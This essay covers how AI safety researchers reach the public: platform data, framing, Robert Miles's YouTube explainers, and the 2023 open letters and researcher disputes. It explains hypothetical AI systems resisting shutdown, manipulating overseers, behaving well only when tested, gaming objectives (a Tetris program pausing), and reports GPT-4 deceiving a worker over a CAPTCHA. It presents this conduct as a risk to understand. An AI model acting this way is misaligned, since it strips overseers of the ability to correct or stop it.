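# How AI safety researchers speak to the public on social media: audience, framing and credibility

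## Who speaks about AI risk, to whom, and what credibility means

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Many worry that future systems will escape human control. For most of the field's short history, they discussed this with one another, AI developers and a few officials. In recent years, some have taken the argument to the public on X (formerly Twitter), YouTube and TikTok, and nonprofits have started paying popular video makers to spread it.

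Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates are rough, and two people who both say 10% may be thinking of different outcomes and different decades. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) puts the median estimate among surveyed machine-learning researchers at 5 to 10%.

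### Why a machine would resist being switched off

Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Holden Karnofsky wrote when the foundation was called Open Philanthropy, gives a version of the core argument that a lay reader can follow. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward and learns whatever behaviour increases it. DeepMind's Atari player received the game score as its reward and became very good at many Atari games. In a video game, playing well is more or less the only way to get a high score. A much more capable system acting in the world could also tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, and then keep people from repairing the sensor or shutting the system down. This would be a formally correct solution to the problem its designers set, and the argument doesn't assume that the system hates people or wants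 to live. The behaviour may also appear only once the system is sophisticated and has a lot of real-world data, so the system could pass its tests and turn out to be dangerous later.

The same reasoning applies to goals unrelated to reward sensors. In a 2025 essay on AI outreach, Noah Wilson imagines an AI whose job is to design a nuclear power plant. The AI has a reason to get more computing power, which would help with the design, and to prevent a shutdown, which would leave the design unfinished. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals because they help with almost any final goal, much as money does for people. This might be harmless if the final goal were exactly right, but developers often get something other than what they intended. Wilson gives the example of a Tetris program that was given the task of not losing and learned to pause the game just before it lost.

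Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, explains AI risk with two animal analogies. Humans control tigers because humans are smarter, and people who build a dam don't hate the ants whose hill is in the way.

Many experts doubt that AI threatens human extinction, or doubt that the threat is urgent. A skeptic might doubt that real systems will pursue a goal single-mindedly, or that they will be able to outwit everyone monitoring them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026) reports that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. This is compatible with the survey median, because a researcher can reject claims of imminent danger and still put the chance of eventual extinction at one in twenty.

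### Speakers and audiences

Staff at AI labs have direct knowledge of unreleased systems, but they work for companies with something to sell. Academics are more independent but usually have less access. Researchers at nonprofits often produce evidence for policymakers. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer who left the AI company Anthropic in 2022, founded the nonprofit Palisade Research. He later decided that there was plenty of research on loss of control but too few people to explain it.

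Full-time communicators do that explaining, typically through explainers, which are videos or posts meant mainly to teach an idea. Campaigners want a particular policy. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (jacobjacob, 2023) is a conversation between Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, and Elmore, who organises protests for a pause in AI development. Both had attended the same protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco, so the two roles can overlap. A viewer who sees a single clip has little way of telling whether the speaker is a communicator or a campaigner.

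Their audiences differ at least as much. Machine-learning peers can check a technical claim, and any technical fix will need their cooperation. Recruits are the few listeners who might change careers. Officials can write rules, and the general public can give them a reason to. A message that works on one group may fail with another, so framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress, matters a great deal to these speakers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at ControlAI, a British nonprofit, with using extinction to win public support for safety measures from over a hundred parliamentarians. It then argues that extinction is the wrong frame for moving voters. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, gives this some support. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites its finding that the public ranked existential risk lowest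 among possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

### How X and YouTube differ

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026 and asked which platforms they ever use.

| Share who ever use it | YouTube | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 84% | 37% | 18% |
| Ages 18–29 | 95% | 65% | 31% |
| Ages 65 and over | 65% | 11% | 7% |
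| Men | 85% | 31% | 23% |
| Women | 83% | 43% | 14% |
| High school or less | 77% | 43% | 14% |
| College graduates | 90% | 28% | 22% |
| Republicans and leaners | 84% | 33% | 20% |
| Democrats and leaners | 86% | 42% | 19% |

YouTube is the obvious place to reach the general public. In Pew's 2025 survey, 48% of US adults said they used it daily, according to MarketingProfs' *Social media platform trends in the US*. X is much smaller in the United States, though Social Media Today found a figure of about 550 million users worldwide in a May 2026 filing by its owner, SpaceX. X appeals to AI researchers because machine-learning researchers announce papers and critique each other's there, and journalists follow the discussion.

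The formats also encourage speakers to communicate differently. A standard X post holds 280 characters, though paying users can write far more and anyone can chain posts into a thread. A YouTube video can run for an hour and include diagrams. X's main feed favours posts that are likely to draw likes, reposts and replies, even angry replies. YouTube's recommendations depend more on whether people click and keep watching, and the site may go on recommending a video for years. Both systems reward a quick emotional pull, while careful reasoning about risk requires readers to slow down. *Why social media algorithms are actively hurting EA*, whose author used to work on product growth, describes the rule in that field as making users feel something instantly and giving them an easy way to share it.

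A researcher can give different talks to colleagues and to a parliamentary committee, but on X both groups read the same post. The post usually reaches colleagues first, because they follow the account, and reposts then carry it to strangers who know nothing about the paper behind it.

### Technical credibility and public trust

It is important to distinguish technical credibility from public trust. Technical credibility is a speaker's standing with machine-learning researchers, earned by making claims that hold up to their scrutiny. Public trust is lay people's belief that a speaker is competent, honest and well-meaning.

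Suppose a researcher posts, "Our model disabled its off switch in 7 of 100 trials, but only after we told it to finish at any cost, so please don't panic." Colleagues think better of the researcher for disclosing the condition that produced the result. A lay reader may well see someone who built a machine that disables its off switch and is now telling everyone to calm down. If the post ended at "trials", the researcher would probably gain credibility with the public, who would get a plain warning, and lose it with colleagues, who would be annoyed to find the missing condition in the paper.

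Some researchers met disapproval from colleagues for discussing AI risk long before they had a public audience. *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* describes a workplace where it was a faux pas to bring up the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), even over lunch. Colleagues found the subject distracting and low status, and also rude because it implied that their own work was a problem. The account is one person's memory of one group. Researchers have since run experiments on a separate question, whether speaking out reduces the public's trust in scientists.

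### The insider strategy

For years the field followed an insider strategy, seeking influence through laboratories, officials and academics instead of mass audiences. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) is an example. The institute, a nonprofit with Tegmark as president, brought leading AI builders to Puerto Rico, with no media present and a rule against sharing anyone's remarks without permission. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, the organisers did not make the event public until it was over.

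They had some reason for this. Tegmark complained that within a day of the institute's open letter on AI research, the media were calling it "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising.

Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Coefficient Giving turned that fear of distortion into a chain of consequences. Publicity leads to inaccurate coverage, which raises the risk of premature regulation, and then machine-learning researchers who oppose the regulation become hostile to discussing the risks at all. Two things in the essay weaken the chain a little. Karnofsky thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, so the argument loses much of its force for anyone who now wants regulation. And the hostility was mostly a forecast. Of 35 AI researchers whom the foundation approached, with particular effort to find sceptics, 25 talked, and fewer of them were strongly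 sceptical than it had expected. (A few prominent likely sceptics declined, so the sample flatters the cause somewhat.)

First impressions were another worry. The Centre for Effective Altruism is a hub of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. Its 2017 post *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* rates channels by how much of an idea's nuance they preserve. A heated political argument on Twitter rates badly on every measure because it has no room for many ideas or for depth, produces little useful feedback, and changes hardly anyone's mind. The post also borrows a model from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt that separates how much people know about an idea from how warmly they feel towards it. If a crude article reaches 1,000 people and wins over 50, the other 950 have also formed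 an opinion, and some of them would have joined after a proper explanation. The movement then gains supporters in the short term but reduces the total number it can ever have.

Critics inside the movement accepted some of this but still disliked the policy. *Revisiting EA's media policy* objects that the community adopted its media habits too quickly, without discussing the trade-offs. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong* grants that social media is a low-fidelity channel but still argues for an official presence there.

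A darker fear was that the public would panic. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder* (2022) describes a rough consensus in effective altruism that bluntness about AI "would cause social havoc", and suggests a stock market collapse or general lawlessness as examples. This fear has held up poorly, since the trailer for a documentary about the threat has had 5.8 million views on YouTube and no such collapse followed.

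The worry that outreach would politicise AI risk has held up better. Once people treat an issue as a sign of party loyalty, they stop judging it on its merits, and nobody can undo that. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that by 2026, campaign groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures close to President Trump were calling the AI safety community "doomers", a usually hostile label for people who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, said that money going to both camps had polarised the field. So the worry came partly true, though it's hard to blame outreach for all of it when the industry was also spending heavily. In the discussion of *Shift resources to advocacy now*, a supporter of campaigning insists that advocacy aimed at both parties is harmless. The best evidence for that is probably a 2026 declaration on AI policy whose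 endorsers range from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders.

One fear about publicizing AI risk is that it will feed a race, because anyone who learns that AI may outthink every human also learns that it would be worth having first. Grace examines this race with a toy game, using invented numbers, in which two players each decide whether to build. Each builder gives up 1 unit and a lone builder takes 10 from the other player, but if anybody builds there is some chance that both lose 10 instead. With no chance of disaster, building is always the better move. At a 50% chance, a lone builder loses 1 unit on average, so it is better not to build if the other player doesn't. If the other player does build, a player who builds loses 6 on average and one who abstains loses 10, so it is better to build too. Building against an idle rival is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 45%. Whether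 publicity feeds a race would then depend on whether people mainly learn from it that AI is powerful, which makes racing look attractive, or that AI is likely to ruin whoever builds it, which makes racing look unattractive.

### The case for going public

The democratic argument dates back to the time of the closed conference. In 2015, Tegmark answered people who said that humans deserve to be replaced by machines by saying that any parent would want a say in the decision. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to the power of corporations and investors, who are shaping the rules for a technology that will reach everyone. This argument doesn't depend on the public reaching the right answer, so it is hard to rebut with worries about distortion.

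Insiders accepted recruitment more easily than any other argument for speaking publicly. Even *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, after laying out the case for silence, asks about all the people who would help if they knew about the problem.

Political pressure did the most to change minds. *Expanding communication about AGI* identified lack of public support as a likely bottleneck for any AGI policy. Wilson argues that market incentives and international competition will keep companies from slowing down voluntarily, so only a mass movement can make governments step in. Wilson also cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 67% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried about it little or not at all, a gap that campaigners see as an opportunity.

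Grace disputed the insiders' premises. One was that agitation would make AI researchers see safety people as, in the researcher Steven Byrnes's words, "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that plenty of people outside the safety community could do the agitating. Another premise was that if professors on Twitter won't accept the argument, ordinary people never will. Grace had talked about AI risk with Uber drivers and a makeup artist without any trouble, and tentatively guessed that the immovable sceptics were concentrated in intellectual circles close to the field. These conversations are only anecdotes, and it is easy for a driver to agree with a passenger.

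The two sides disagree most over her answer to the fear of clumsy regulation. She argues that even ignorant rules slow things down, so a public that misunderstands the details can still help. That works if the aim is to slow AI development in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants one specific safety measure and needs lawmakers to get it right.

After ChatGPT made AI a mainstream subject, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) asked why nobody had plans ready for convincing the wider world. One organiser replied that the field's thinkers had little faith in the wider information environment and had sometimes discouraged broad outreach. A researcher at an industry laboratory had expected public debate to get worse once the subject went mainstream, and had chosen instead to advise people making important decisions. Another commenter disagreed that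 the field was unprepared, saying public communication had gone rather well thanks to twenty years of groundwork. *Keep chasing AI safety press coverage*, from earlier that year, urged communicators to appear on any news outlet that would host them, because even the biggest stories last a median of seven days.

When AI safety researchers began speaking to the public, they could no longer rely on the technical terms they used with each other. In 2026, Ladish told a gathering of video makers in Berkeley, "No one will understand you," and said that ordinary people don't talk about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) or mesa-optimizers (systems that develop goals of their own during training).

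## Robert Miles: explaining alignment papers on YouTube

Robert Miles had been using such terms on YouTube for years by the time Ladish gave this warning, and people kept watching because he explains the terms as he goes. His video *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem* has "mesa-optimizers" in its subtitle. In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, an August 2025 interview, Shapira calls him the most popular AI safety teacher on YouTube.

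Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and began a PhD in AI because he assumed that working on AI safety meant becoming a researcher. He started appearing on Computerphile, a YouTube channel where computer scientists explain their subject. There he talked about AI safety, which academic computer scientists mostly ignored at the time, and he eventually gave up the PhD to do this full time. When he started his own channel, *Robert Miles AI Safety*, he mentioned it on Computerphile and had about a thousand subscribers before his videos had a thousand views in total.

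Miles paid for the early videos himself, and later relied on grants and on viewers' payments through Patreon. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020), a charitable fund that supports many small AI safety projects, renewed its earlier support for him with $60,000. When it first backed him, videos on his own channel averaged about 20,000 views, while his Computerphile appearances often passed 100,000. By 2020 his own average had roughly quintupled. AGI Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)* lists the channel as having 145,000 subscribers in November 2023, and its top video as having about 600,000 views. By Miles's own count in 2025, people had spent about 773,000 hours watching his channel, and he estimated about twice that for the Computerphile videos in which he appeared as a guest.

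The fund's reasons for paying him describe fairly well what an explainer should do. Miles presents alignment as a computer science problem to technical people whose profession it concerns, without dividing researchers into good and bad. He asks researchers at places like DeepMind which concepts need a better explanation, and he cares more about interesting future researchers than reaching the largest possible audience. His approach is fairly close to the insider strategy, except that anyone can watch his videos.

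### The stop-button video

In the Computerphile video *AI "stop button" problem*, Miles (2017) asks how anyone could fit an off switch to an artificial general intelligence. The underlying research topic is corrigibility, which means that an AI system accepts correction or shutdown from the people responsible for it. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, Miles coined the term. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a score. The technical claim is that an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score will usually have a preference about whether its off switch is pressed, and will act on that preference.

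Miles turns this into a story about a robot. Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, an automatic summary of the video, follows the story step by step. You ask the robot for a cup of tea. A baby is in its way, and its utility function gives value to tea but not to babies, so you rush to press the stop button. The robot fights you off because it can't make tea if it is switched off.

The obvious fix, giving the robot points for shutdown too, is hard to get right. Suppose the robot scores 10 points for tea and loses 1 for the effort of making it. If shutdown also scores 10, the robot immediately presses its own button because that takes less effort. If shutdown scores 5, the robot will fight you for the button whenever fighting loses it fewer than 4 points. If shutdown scores exactly 9, the robot is indifferent, and any small change in its circumstances makes it prefer one or the other.

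Miles next moves the button to where only a human can press it, which gives the robot a reason to manipulate the human. If staying on serves its goal, the robot behaves well around the baby only during testing, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Keeping the button secret fails too, because a clever enough system will guess that its makers installed one. Patching each failure separately works only if somebody thinks of every failure in advance.

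Some viewers concluded that Miles had simply designed a bad robot. In *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, a discussion on the Boing Boing forum, one commenter called the video "disappointing" and said that Miles's worries were all about "oversimplified ways we would never do things". Another replied that the tea obviously stands in for a more complex and useful goal. I think the reply is right, because a robot that also values babies will walk around the baby and still have a preference about whether its button is pressed. But the objection shows a real weakness in the example, since people remember the baby, which is the easiest part to fix.

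A draft answer for the website AISafety.info, also titled *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, avoids this by starting with a human example, a parent who cares deeply about their child and not at all about their own life. The parent still has a reason to stay alive because the child needs them, and readers are unlikely to object that the parent is badly designed.

The video also doesn't address whether a real AI system would have anything like a utility function, a question that matters more to researchers. Engineers don't write one into a modern neural network. They specify a loss function, a measure of error, and a training process adjusts the network until the error is low. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the basis for Miles's mesa-optimizer video, asks when a network trained this way will itself be an optimizer, a system that searches for ways to achieve some objective, and what that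 objective will be. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that such a network poses two alignment problems. Outer alignment means matching the loss function to what people want, and inner alignment means matching the objective the network actually learns to the loss function. A network could do well throughout training while pursuing a different objective that happened to give the same results there.

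*Mesa-Optimization*, a simpler written account that praises Miles's video, uses evolution as its analogy. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced human brains, which search for ways to get what humans want. The comparison makes the idea of two optimizers easy to grasp, but it doesn't show how often training will produce the second one. The stop-button argument depends on that frequency. Without it, the argument shows only that if a system competently pursues a goal, it has a reason to resist shutdown.

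Miles returned to the button in a follow-up on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a proposal in which the AI tries to maximise the human's reward but has to learn from the human what that reward is. According to Summify, such a system has a reason to leave the button alone, because a human reaching for it is evidence that the system has misunderstood. For example, if a robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to you and a 30% chance of being worth −20, going ahead regardless is worth 1 on average. Letting you stop the bad plans is worth 7, so the robot lets you. But if the robot is 99% sure its plan is good, and you wrongly stop one good plan in twenty, going ahead is worth 9.7 and deferring to you about 9.4, so it overrides the button. The follow-up includes the same caveat, that an overconfident AI may decide it knows better.

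One of the sceptics on the Boing Boing forum had independently got partway to this proposal by suggesting a robot whose goal is to do as much as possible of what its owner wants. That seems to count in the video's favour, since even someone who rejected its argument had understood the problem well enough to work on it.

### The best video on its subject

In a 2021 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*, Miles said that when he covers a subject, he wants "that video to be the best video about that subject". If he would send a curious person to somebody else's video, he sees no reason to make his own. The host, Spencer Greenberg, added that a video only needs to be the best for some audience, since a researcher may be better off reading the paper, and Miles agreed.

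He also refuses to say anything false for the sake of simplicity. He told Shapira that the core ideas aren't complicated and that he can leave a lot out without including a false sentence. He learned to do this partly by answering strangers' questions on Reddit, where he could see what bored people and where they got lost. He usually avoids interviews, because he can't script and edit what he says in them.

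The rule keeps Miles's output small and irregular. He told Clearer Thinking that he works slowly, often abandons a video partway through, and has a "very sporadic release schedule". YouTube favours channels that upload regularly, so a creator who lived on advertising would have trouble working like this. Miles can afford to follow the rule because he has income from Patreon and the grants.

Publishing slowly does little harm when a video explains a basic idea such as the stop-button problem, which is much the same as it was in 2017. It is a bigger drawback when the news moves quickly. Around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, when public interest in AI was very high, about a year passed between two videos on Miles's channel.

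Miles also noticed that the format gives viewers who want to do something after a video no obvious next step. In 2021 he opened a Discord server, at first for about a hundred patrons. A bot called Stampy collects questions from his YouTube comments and posts them there, members draft answers, and Stampy publishes an answer once it has enough votes. A vote counts for more if other members have rated the voter's own answers highly, and Miles's judgement has a fixed weight of one. This lets him answer far more viewers than he could alone without giving up much control over quality. His channel has since added *AI Safety Career Advice! (And So Can You!)*, which addresses the same problem more directly.

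### Do the videos recruit researchers?

In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels. Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

The sample is strange, though, because Abramovitch found about 46 of the 50 people at Mox, a gathering place in San Francisco, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday, and messaged the other four, who already worked in the field. He acknowledged that this skewed the answers towards San Francisco and AI safety. Michael Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, objected in the comments that the question was biased too. He argued that anyone asked for an AI safety YouTuber would think of Miles, who for about eight years had been more or less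 the only person making AI safety videos by talking to a camera.

Trazzi also suspected that Abramovitch had reasoned backwards, from "valuable people watch Miles" to "people who watch Miles are valuable". Even if 500 people entered the field because of one video with 600,000 views, each from a different person, fewer than one viewer in a thousand would have become a researcher. The rest might have enjoyed the video and forgotten it, or decided that AI safety was silly and never looked at it again. The 50 interviews would have the same results either way, because people who were put off don't go to AI safety gatherings in San Francisco. The unimpressed commenters on Boing Boing are examples of such people, but nobody knows how many there are.

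The three recruits can't know what would have happened without the videos either, since someone willing to watch twenty minutes on inner alignment for fun might have found the subject anyway.

Other evidence is weaker. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the 2020 grant for the Long-Term Future Fund, said it wouldn't surprise him if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the previous year had done so through Miles's channel. This is an informed guess by a funder who already liked the work. In the 2020 survey of the effective altruism movement, only 17 respondents named a YouTube channel as where they first heard of it, and nine named one of two French channels. However, 17 people is very few, and the question measured how people heard about effective altruism rather than how they entered AI safety.

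Miles argues that surveys might undercount videos because people like to cite the most prestigious source they can get away with. Someone who watched a video about a book, he told Clearer Thinking, will say they got the idea from the book. He thinks this makes YouTube neglected, and that anyone working there has to accept "a bit of a status hit". His explanation is plausible, and the habit would bias a general survey against him, but Abramovitch's question was biased in his favour because it asked specifically about YouTubers.

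I think the videos have brought some people into the field, probably many more than three, but that nobody has measured what share of viewers join. A proper test would follow a random sample of first-time viewers, including those who clicked away.

Habryka thought there was at least a 5% chance that rapid growth would harm the field, because new recruits could make coordination harder, spread bad ideas or lack the background to contribute. He funded Miles anyway, partly because he trusted him to stop if growth proved harmful.

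Rational Animations makes animated videos on AI risk and other large questions, such as why humanity has seen no aliens. The team has spent more than all the other channels in Abramovitch's comparison combined. Animation can show a process that a presenter could only describe. But no presenter appears on screen, so viewers have no particular person to come to trust or to name as a favourite YouTuber. Trazzi thought that Miles's visible face partly explained why people in the field remembered him. Miles also narrates Rational Animations, which complicates the comparison because some people who learned about AI risk from that channel heard it from him.

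### From technical problems to politics

The fund had praised Miles in 2020 for keeping politics out of his videos. That became harder after GPT-4 was released. Within days he was back on Computerphile, where he said he feared an arms race between AI developers, as Lethal Intelligence recounts in *Curb your AI safety*. When he returned to his own channel after the long gap, he discussed the year's events, including an experiment in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) by pretending to be blind.

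In August 2025 he told Shapira that he had become "a little bit more political, but small p political". The technical questions still interested him most, but he had come to think that the outcome depended more on what people did. He was planning more videos about common arguments that he considered wrong, as he had done years before in *10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety*, a series of rebuttals.

Miles is more pessimistic about the danger than his manner suggests. He told Shapira that any p(doom) between 10% and 90% was defensible, but that arguing over the number was odd. If engineers disagreed about whether a skyscraper had an 80% or a 3% chance of collapsing and killing everyone inside, he said, nobody would tell them to build it and find out. He also dislikes the word "doomer", because doom implies that there is no escape. He compares the situation to a ship that is heading for an iceberg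 but still has time to steer.

Shapira pressed him on whether such a calm delivery misleads people. Someone who hears about possible extinction in the tone of a nature documentary may reasonably conclude that it isn't urgent. Miles partly agreed. "I don't want people to read from my calm that everything is okay," he said, and he thought somebody should be screaming and shouting. But he didn't think it should be him, partly because of his temperament and partly because many of his listeners would stop listening. He has joined protests but feels uncomfortable at them because slogans short enough to chant are usually not quite true.

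I find this persuasive for the audience he already has. Viewers who came from Computerphile to hear about utility functions would probably trust Miles less if he shouted. I am much less sure that a calm tone works on people who would never click on a computer science video, and his channel can't provide evidence about them.

Miles also shares the old worry that publicity speeds up the race to build AI. He said that some people stop listening once they are convinced that AI could become extremely powerful, and then help build it faster.

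## The 2023 extinction statement and the argument among researchers on Twitter

Miles takes viewers through an argument one step at a time, and he mostly reaches people who are willing to sit through it. In spring 2023, two nonprofits instead each published a short text about the dangers of AI and relied on its signatories to make the public take it seriously.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to step in if the labs wouldn't stop on their own. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures.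 The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks.

The letter's many proposals gave people a lot to object to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute replied in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power.

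Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and people added false signatures. These included the names of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The most damaging criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote lists a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", as evidence that AI can pose profound risks to humanity. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, which they had made themselves. But they thought phrases like "powerful digital minds" lead readers to imagine somebody behind a chatbot's text, and so to blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built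 it. They also said the letter ignored harms already happening, such as worker exploitation, data theft, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

The last accusation is a little unfair, since the letter does mention propaganda and lost jobs, though only as questions about the future. It criticises the labs for racing each other, but not for any harm their existing products had done.

### One sentence and 350 names

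On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that contained no proposals. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among them, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center had checked each signature by email or through personal contact, so it avoided the embarrassment of false names, which had appeared on the pause letter.

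The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was short because he wanted to unite experts who were worried about AI but disagreed about the exact dangers or the remedies. He thought a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". A long list would also lose support, since if 95% of experts would accept any one proposal, and their objections were unrelated, only about 21% would accept all thirty. Altman signed the statement, although he had criticised the pause letter.

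Hendrycks also wanted to correct what he called a common misconception, even among AI researchers, that only "a handful of doomers" were worried. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes this aim as creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Suppose 40 researchers in a field of 100 are worried, but each will speak up only if at least 20 others will. If each thinks about five colleagues are worried, nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm the guess. A public list of all 40 names would fix this in a day. An anonymous survey could correct the number, but it wouldn't tell a nervous researcher which colleagues would also speak up.

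Securing this agreement meant leaving out any argument. The sentence did not explain how AI might cause extinction, how likely that was, when it might happen or what anyone should do. Meyer suspected that this was a big part of its appeal to company heads, who could advertise the power of their technology without limiting their own options.

Some signatories did not agree that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Two days after the statement came out, the security expert Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think it did. He had read the statement as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". The headlines surprised him because nearly all of them led with that word, and he concluded that he should stop signing group statements.

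The one-sentence statement gave lay readers little to judge except who had signed it. Relying on the signatories works well as long as the famous researchers agree, but a reader persuaded by two Turing Award winners has no obvious way to answer a third who disagrees with them.

### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. A video script by jai quotes him as saying of advanced AI that "it's not clear to me that we can solve this problem". Bengio published an essay that month on how "rogue AIs" might arise, meaning autonomous systems whose behaviour could be catastrophic for a large part of humanity. Fortune (2023) reported that Bengio, who had spent his career building the technology, felt "lost" and was questioning his life's work. The same article said all three Turing Award winners were warning the industry to slow down, which was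 wrong about LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Neither he nor any of Meta's leaders had signed the statement.

The disagreement became a public quarrel that October on X, formerly Twitter. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, had told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring in strict regulation and shut out competitors. Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak about the existential threat, and that this "does not fit this conspiracy theory", as Business Insider reports.

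LeCun's position was subtler than Ng's. According to VentureBeat, he said that he had never used the word "lying" and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried. He thought they were wrong to believe that superhuman AI was imminent and would share all the characteristics of current language models. He also thought they were arrogant to trust only themselves with the technology. In a post of 29 October that DailyAI reproduces, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which means getting rules written to suit the companies being regulated. He said Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping people who wanted to ban open-source AI.

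Hinton's reply answers Ng but not LeCun. Giving up a job at Google is good evidence that Hinton meant what he said, but it doesn't show whether his warnings helped Google, because lobbyists can use sincere warnings. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta was releasing its models openly and a ban would have hurt it. Readers of this exchange would have learned a lot about the researchers' motives but very little about whether a superhuman machine would obey people.

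The sceptics' technical reasons were too long for a post. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI depends on people to mine its metals, build its chips and run its power stations, and that a superintelligent system would notice this and want to keep people alive. They argue that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that each step towards one would give people a chance to intervene. Three of the four authors held positions at Mila, the institute Bengio founded, so he was disagreeing with researchers at his own workplace.

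The argument is a good reason to doubt that extinction is imminent. It is less reassuring about the long term, because people would have to use those chances, and a company that stopped automating would lose money to one that continued. A capable system could also behave well until it no longer needed anyone, just as Miles's robot behaves well while somebody is testing it.

Bengio responded to uncertainty differently, joining Hinton and 22 other experts that autumn in a paper that urged companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio and wrote that they were still good friends.

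### The distraction objection

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, were less friendly. They rejected talk of extinction as firmly as LeCun did, but they wanted stricter rules for AI companies, while he worried about rules going too far. Emily Bender, a computational linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", responded to the extinction statement by tweeting that people should worry about the real harms done by corporations, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Mitchell was angry that Hinton hadn't spoken out while he had power at Google, especially after the company forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off," she told Fortune (2023).

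Their objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Richards and colleagues made the most careful version of this argument in 2023. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have limited money, and people take cues from one another about what matters, so making extinction a global priority means giving something else less priority. In Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo pointed out that the statement's use of the word "priority" seemed to imply this tradeoff. He added that addressing a distant threat costs companies little, since they can fund a few workshops and donate to computer science labs for much less than it would take to fix biased products or compensate displaced workers.

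Richards and colleagues also argue that limits on releasing AI models openly make sense if the fear is an uncontrollable machine, but could make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI systems and could strengthen monopolies. The two concerns conflict directly on this issue, so a legislature would have to choose between them even if it had unlimited time.

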